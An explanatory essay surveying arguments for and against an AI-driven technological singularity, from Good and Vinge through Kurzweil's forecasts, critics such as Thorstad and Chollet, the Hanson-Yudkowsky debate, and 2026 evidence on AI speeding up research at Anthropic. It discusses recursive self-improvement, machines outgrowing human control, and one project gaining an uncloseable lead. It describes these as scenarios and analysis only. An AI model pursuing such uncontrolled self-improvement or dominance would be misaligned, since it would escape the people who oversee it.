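# Will advanced AI trigger a technological singularity?

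## What the singularity means, and Good's and Vinge's argument for it

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history. People would create an intelligence greater than any human's, that intelligence would take over invention, and progress would speed up so much that earlier expectations about the future would no longer apply. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a quantity becomes infinite or the usual equations stop working. Most people who apply it to technology today have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, though the early writers allowed for other ways to create a greater-than-human intelligence.

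Three claims share the name "singularity", and a person can accept one and reject the other two. The oldest is about technology in general. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technical progress that kept accelerating and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann probably had ordinary progress in mind.

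The second claim is the intelligence explosion, proposed by the British statistician I. J. Good. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research, and each round is faster than the last until machines are far above human level. Vinge's own claim is that nobody living before the change can predict what minds greater than ours will do once they drive events. He first saw this problem among novelists who tried to extrapolate technology honestly and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes Good's explosion to be the core meaning of the word, and most of the serious argument has been about that.

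### Three growth curves

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time, but it can be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year. With a doubling every two years, the same increase takes twenty years.

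In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Human population once seemed to grow this way. In their 1960 paper *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population history and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Growth slowed in the second half of the twentieth century, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population growth turned out to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens at a ceiling. It is hard to tell where that ceiling is from the steep early part of the curve alone.

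Exponential growth is enough for von Neumann's kind of acceleration, because a constant percentage of a growing total is a growing amount. An intelligence explosion, in which each advance comes sooner than the last, needs the percentage rate itself to rise, which makes growth hyperbolic at least for a while. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad describes, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so even believers expect growth to slow eventually, but only after machines have far surpassed us. Vinge's claim about prediction doesn't depend on a particular growth curve. A single jump to a mind well outside the human range would be enough, even if growth stopped there.

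### Good's argument, and the condition he attached

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, was already making the argument in a 1959 report, but people usually quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could, and those machines would be better designers still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

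Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both end their quotations of the passage just before those words. Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Vinge thought this hopeless because, in his view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

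Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. That error reflects on his sense of timing but doesn't affect his argument, which is only about what would follow if such a machine existed. His guess about how it would be built has held up much better. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

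### Vinge's dates, and how he thought he might be wrong

Vinge described four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making the human mind.

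The first three routes need better hardware, which had been improving along a remarkably steady curve for decades. On that basis, Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years from now.

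Vinge expected a speed-up by analogy with the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such experiments much faster still would be to us roughly what we are to animals. Vinge also thought nobody could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, and a government that forbade it would only let someone else get ahead.

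Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, in which case the hardware of the day could be up to ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further progress required. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever become superhumanly intelligent.

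That sign didn't appear on schedule. Thorstad, who is no friend of the singularity, puts the best chips at 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which works out at one doubling every two years. (He also thinks the trend is close to its end.)

By the time of a talk in February 2007, Vinge had come to see software, instead of hardware, as the likely obstacle to the singularity. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007) describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to use all the computing power available. Large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for faster chips then disappears, and hardware stops improving even though no physical limit prevents it. By 2040 the singularity still hasn't happened. Vinge wanted his audience to plan for this future, but he still considered the singularity the most likely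 non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

### What Good left out

Good's argument shows, at most, that a better designer can design something better still. It doesn't say how much better, or how soon.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a simple case in which each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before. The improvements can go on forever, but the machines never get past twice their starting intelligence.

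The timing is just as uncertain. In 1996 Yudkowsky offered a calculation that Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs as capable as humans take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But this assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each needs twice as much work as the last, each doubling still takes two years. If each needs four times as much, they take two years, then four, then eight.

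Yudkowsky later called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and explained it by comparison with a nuclear reactor. A reactor's behavior depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, it was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Most of the neutrons were released immediately, and only the small fraction released later carried the number past one. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought it to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky argues that AI research has a similar number, and that the future looks completely different depending on whether it is below one (which he calls a fizzle), slightly above one, or far above it. Nobody could calculate that number in advance for AI, as Fermi could for his reactor.

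Chalmers tried to repair the argument by making every step explicit, so that a critic would have to say which one fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. He makes all three conditional on no disaster or deliberate decision getting in the way.

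Chalmers defends the first premise by pointing out that the brain is a biological machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on people being able to extend whatever method produces AI. Not all methods can be extended. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Computer programs and learning algorithms, though, can nearly always be improved.

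The argument reaches an intelligence explosion through its third premise, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It would be enough for this to hold for a hundred steps or so within one suitable family of machines. A hundred successive gains of 10% would multiply intelligence by almost 14,000. But if each gain is half the previous one, falling from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, a possibility Chalmers raises, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

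The repair supplies the premise Good left out but offers little evidence for it. Chalmers's main example is Turing, who he says was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet helped to produce the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance. In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the first paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, and there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. Presumably no such explosion would happen, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't turn out teachers who are 10% better, and pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who believes in the intelligence explosion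 has to explain why designing machines is different.

### Two objections

Thorstad (2024) challenges the growth assumption directly. He argues that Turing is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can agree that gains were proportionate then, but they doubt that gains stay proportionate over many rounds.

Thorstad's case for doubt is mostly historical. Good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace only by adding money and people, while the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine tenths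 of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy, are a further constraint. Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

I find the last of these the weakest.

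In chess and Go ratings, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, so linear growth in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had warned more generally that whether intelligence "explodes" depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

The best reply to the rest uses Thorstad's own chip figures. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, but the doublings continued because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. Human researchers are slow to train and expensive to hire. If AI does the research, each advance can also supply more and faster researchers, so the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. We can't settle that from history, because no earlier field could manufacture its own scientists. Thorstad also concedes that falling productivity may not severely threaten progress a short way beyond the present;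 he disputes growth across many orders of magnitude. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on this philosophical criticism, rates the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but a short burst of self-improvement, large enough to matter for safety, as credible.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that a mind works with a particular body, surroundings and set of problems, so intelligence is not a quantity inside the brain that someone could simply increase. Most human ability, in his view, lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A better brain alone would therefore soon be limited by everything around it.

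Chalmers had answered earlier critics who made similar points about bodies and culture. If intelligence requires these, he replied, engineers can supply them by giving an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings. This seems right, but it supports the possibility of an explosion more than its speed, because laboratories and institutions take longer to build than software. Yudkowsky's work suggests another answer. The ancestors of humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. The difference in brains mattered enormously even though the two lineages started out in much the same world.

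### One project or the whole economy?

Even people who expect an explosion disagree about where it would happen. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson asked whether anyone would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to eventually take over most of the world's industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this huge head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued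 that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the key factor was how quickly a project's output feeds back into the project, and that an AI could redesign its own intelligence, whereas Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains.

Hanson also appeals to the history of economic growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three events that suddenly and lastingly raised the world's growth rate: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. He says the gains were more widely shared each time, mainly because there were better ways of spreading innovations. He calls this history a "useful if weak" guide, and three cases can hardly support a stronger one. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much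 larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Yudkowsky argued that they would and Hanson argued against, according to *Hanson debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence explosion is more likely to happen inside one project if there are few leading projects, if they keep their research secret, and if their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to the others. It is less likely to stay inside one project if many similar AIs trade improvements. He leans towards a single project, mostly because he expects the returns on reinvestment to be very large. With large enough returns, a seven-day lead could grow into a gap that no competitor closes.

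The argument about location therefore depends on the same unknown number as the argument about whether an explosion happens at all. Hanson's alternative also involves rapid growth. In a 1998 paper, he modelled an economy in which computers running copies of human minds do the skilled work, and found that it would double in size within months.

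## Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045, and his critics

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil tries to calculate when a singularity will happen, whereas Good and Vinge mostly guessed. Since 1999 he has forecast human-level AI by 2029, and since his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he has forecast a singularity in 2045. He came to forecasting in the early 1980s, when he was tracking the price of computing to time the release of his inventions and noticed that it fell along a smooth exponential curve.

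### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The plot curved upward on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

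The curve ran through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed its own S-curve, but engineers moved to the next whenever one levelled off, so the S-curves joined into one long rise. Moore's law, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

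Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns, which he attributes to feedback. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and success attracts money, which speeds up the work further. Sceptics cite the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answers that technology draws on better tools and human ingenuity, which grow along with it, and that the limits of matter and energy are more than a century away. His answer explains why engineers would look for a successor technology, but the evidence that they would find one in time is four past handovers.

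*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, puts the idea into equations. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. So dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth with c constant. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, c rises, and the result is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially too. Doublings come ever faster, as in hyperbolic growth, but the curve has a finite value at every date.

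Kurzweil also shows that a true mathematical singularity would require hyperbolic growth, which follows from dW/dt = W^a if a is even slightly above one. He rejects hyperbolic growth because matter and energy are apparently finite and the data fit a double exponential. His preferred equation replaces W^a with W multiplied by its own logarithm. This means that each gain in knowledge helps the next one slightly more than proportionately, but not by enough to reach infinity. Yudkowsky thought nobody could calculate the size of this effect in advance. Kurzweil bases the logarithm on an estimate of how the value of a network grows with its size, which is thin evidence for such an important assumption.

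Critics still tend to read Kurzweil's singularity as a mathematical one. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains it as the point where a function, the rate of progress, breaks down. Kurzweil (2006) had already said in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he meant the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, not a point of infinity.

### Where 2045 comes from

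The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation, which starts with the brain's computing power, rather than from these equations, which do nothing special in that year. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, estimates that it takes 10^16 (ten quadrillion) calculations per second to do what a brain does, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. In his appendix, he allows that simulating every connection between neurons in detail might take a thousand times more. If computing power doubles every year, an error that large delays the forecast by only ten years.

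He agreed that hardware alone was not enough and expected the software to come from studying the brain. Scanners were doubling their resolution about every year, researchers had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, and he thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He predicted that engineers would borrow the brain's methods and that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that people could not tell it from a human in a text conversation. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has bet him $10,000 that no computer will do this before 2030, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

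AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of Kurzweil's calculation from the book. In it, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times as much. Each year's new hardware therefore adds 10^26 calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains. Kurzweil says this is not yet the singularity, because it doesn't expand our intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and he calls that the singularity because a year's new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.

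AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, objects that this doesn't explain why the events of the mid-2040s would transform the world and those of the early 2030s would not. The billion is the number of $1,000 lots in a trillion dollars. The 2045 date depends on Kurzweil's choice of that threshold. On the same curve, a threshold of a thousand times all human brains would have put the singularity in the mid-2030s, and a threshold of a million times would have put it around 2040.

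### What he kept and changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates but redefines the singularity as the merger of people with AI. He expects people to begin connecting their brains to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. If everybody did that, total human intelligence would be millions of times what it is today, far below his old threshold of a billion times.

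Kurzweil argues that progress is on schedule, reporting that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it did in 2005. That gain is enormous but well short of his forecast. It amounts to one doubling every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year and modeled it as shrinking. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have produced a gain of about 262,000 times.

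By Kurzweil's own formula, $1,000 bought roughly 5 × 10^10 calculations per second in 2005. An 11,200-fold increase brings that to about a twentieth of the computing power of a human brain, which he expected $1,000 to buy by 2020. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 won't buy the 10^26 calculations per second in his original 2045 calculation until the early 2070s. Growth has remained exponential, but that calculation also required the growth rate to rise, and it fell.

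Kurzweil could reply that better software multiplies the gains from hardware. He made that point in a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), where he called 2045 "a conservative estimate". In an October 2024 interview on the same page, he was asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion. "No, but it's going to be exponential," he said, adding that exponential growth gets so fast that the two would seem similar. He had written in 2005 that machines would redesign themselves in ever quicker cycles, so he accepts Good's feedback loop and denies only that it ends in a sudden jump.

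He hasn't changed the dates since. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September, says he still holds to his old forecast. His latest statement, published on 21 November in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), contains no dates. He said that AI "did not come from Mars", that people made it, and that it is a way of expanding who they are.

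### Allen and Greaves: software does not follow hardware

Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, who also funded a brain-research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but argued that faster computers would only run existing software faster, and that the software needed for a mind doesn't improve at the same pace as chips.

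AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out three routes to that software, all of which Allen and Greaves thought too slow for 2045. The first is to understand the brain in detail, but neuroscience advances irregularly and runs into what they called a "complexity brake": the more researchers learn, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. The second is to copy a brain without understanding it, but a scan doesn't show how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. The third is to build something equivalent from scratch, which AI research seemed nowhere near doing.

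Many neuroscientists doubted Kurzweil's claims about the brain. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* reports that the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel, asked how brains make minds, said that "no one has the foggiest notion". David Linden, another neuroscientist, accused Kurzweil of confusing data with insight, arguing that the data might be growing exponentially while understanding grew only linearly.

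Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer such objections. He gave examples of software improving faster than hardware. Over fifteen years, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one planning problem, with better processors contributing a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes, half of which he assigned to the brain. The planning example is good evidence that algorithms can improve very quickly, though it concerns a problem that people already knew how to state. The genome argument is weaker, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and a growing brain also depends on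 the body and world around it.

Allen and Greaves have been right about the brain so far. As of late 2026, nobody has the whole-brain models that Kurzweil expected by now. But AI advanced through an approach Allen and Greaves had dismissed, which was to build it from scratch. Engineers trained very large artificial neural networks on vast amounts of text, with little help from neuroscience. Kurzweil was also wrong about the main route to AI, although his 2001 essay had also suggested training massive neural networks and having computers read all the world's literature.

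Software followed hardware more closely than Allen and Greaves expected. Kurzweil recalls a 1964 visit to Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first neural networks. Rosenblatt told him that stacking many layers would overcome the network's weaknesses, but he hadn't tried it, and he died in 1971. Such networks needed more computing power than anyone could afford until the 2010s. Computing per dollar rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and networks with many layers began to work.

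By November 2026 that method had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

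So original work at the top of at least one field did not require a detailed science of the brain. A complexity brake could still slow AI research itself, where there are signs of diminishing returns, and the proof doesn't tell us whether 2045 is right. It does make some recent scepticism look badly timed. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, wrote on 19 October that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away, but in mathematics it arrived about a month later.

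### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, thinks Kurzweil is wrong to project exponential growth. He says that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth follows an S-curve, which levels off. Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but Modis thinks the combined growth from successive technologies will level off too.

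As with population, early data can't show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. The standard S-curve is K/(1 + e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t is time measured from the halfway point. Its early part closely matches the exponential K·e^(rt). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives 1/(1 + e^(rt)), which equals one minus the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The S-curve is therefore 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at half.

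Kurzweil's 2024 chart of computing per dollar spans about seventeen powers of ten. A 10% shortfall from exponential growth would be too small to see on it, and a 50% shortfall would lower a point by less than a third of a power of ten. There would also be little time to notice a slowdown, because the S-curve climbs from a tenth of its ceiling to half in about three of its early doubling times, or roughly four years at Kurzweil's current rate.

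This is also a problem for Modis's estimate of the ceiling. He argues that if growth is following an S-curve, a quantity that has reached the "knee", where the curve seems to turn sharply upward, will grow only about another hundredfold. But an exponential has no real knee, because the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. Computing per dollar has grown far more than a hundredfold since 2005, and in his March 2025 talk Kurzweil still placed us "at the knee of the curve".

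In 2002, Modis fitted an S-curve to the spacing of 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet age. In *Links between entropy, complexity, and the technological singularity* (2022), he pointed out that an exponential trend would have brought five more milestones by then, but he counted none. His S-curve puts the next two at around 2033 and 2078.

The five missing milestones count against the exponential reading, but Modis decides what qualifies as a milestone. If AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis qualifies, it arrived roughly seven years earlier than he forecast.

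### Pinker, Moore and Hofstadter

In a June 2008 special report, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked prominent scientists and technologists about the singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He said that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely, and cited the jet packs and domed cities promised in his childhood. He also denied that processing power alone solves problems. His first point rightly puts the burden of proof on those who predict a singularity, but it doesn't address Kurzweil's evidence. His second is close to Allen's, and the history of neural networks has weakened both in the same way.

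Gordon Moore also called himself a sceptic, though he admitted he didn't know why he felt that way. He said human evolution had produced much more than intellect, such as the ability to manipulate things with our fingers, and he doubted that machines would close the whole gap even if they became intellectually more capable than people. His objection leaves open the possibility of machines with greater intellect, which is all Good's argument requires, at least to get started.

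Pinker has kept to his view. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that intelligence doesn't entail a desire for power. He also argued that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, and that running an algorithm faster cannot replace this testing. In 2022 he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had responded sceptically to Kurzweil's book in a post called *The Singularity Is Far*. Pinker objected that most descriptions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, are either circular or mystical. That seems too strong, since researchers can compare machines with people task by task. His point about testing is stronger. Mathematical proofs need no laboratory, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how fast AI could advance in fields that depend on slow experiments.

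Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and self-reference, did change his mind. In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, he called the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas" that was hard to separate because the two men were not stupid. In the IEEE Spectrum report a year later, he doubted that the singularity would come within the next couple of centuries.

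In the summer of 2023 he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that he thought about AI almost every day and that it depressed him. Computers had beaten the best players at chess and then at Go, and now language models were producing fluent text. He had believed that thinking requires loops in which a system perceives itself, and he hadn't expected so much from networks that pass signals in one direction to produce each word. The speed of progress also frightened him. He feared that machines would soon eclipse humanity and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

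That July he also published an essay in The Atlantic about a text that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written, as if by him, to explain why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought the text sounded nothing like him.

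## Is AI research now speeding itself up? The evidence of 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems, so the feedback loop that Good described in 1965 is running. Whether it leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, a quantity Good's argument left out. Economists have an equation that defines this quantity precisely, and in 2026 outsiders got their first detailed look at relevant data from inside a leading AI company.

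### The condition for an explosion

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much a system can do with a fixed amount of compute (computing power), and let R be research effort. The equation is

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra effort buys. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how fast good ideas get harder to find.

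While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is a constant times A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24, 48 months and so on. Yudkowsky would call this last case a fizzle, even though AI does all the research and never stops improving.

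The 41-month series can't run to its end, because its twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours and companies need weeks or months to train a large model. Any given set of chips presumably also has a best possible program, and growth has to slow as software approaches it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth to infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and stresses the time it takes to go once around the loop. Unless that time keeps shrinking towards zero, growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity, as with Kurzweil's double exponential. But growth doesn't have to reach infinity to be explosive. The first six doublings in the series multiply A by 64 in three years, and none of them takes less than two months.

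The need for compute weakens the loop further, because researchers have to test their ideas and better software doesn't add chips. If ideas and experiments matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, R grows only with the square root of A, so r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. The series that began 12, 8.5, 6 then stays at 12.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argued that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. They concluded from past research on AI software that r could well be above 1, in which case progress could keep accelerating without new chips. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden the same year used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. At 1.2, the series that starts with a 12-month doubling takes about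 nine years to reach infinity instead of 41 months, although fully automated research would probably start with much shorter doublings. The range includes both values at which progress would fizzle out and values at which it would explode, because nobody has good measures of either research effort or software progress.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as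 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

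The unreleased models matter a good deal here. With public models alone, a sceptic could see a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change in pace. Including the internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading hard to defend, Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or statistical method. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because the company tunes its models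 to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any later speed-up look bigger.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. They added that they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that figure is right, a company moving at twice its old pace would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. But the 80% is a subjective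 judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the figure.

### Twelve times faster, or twice?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

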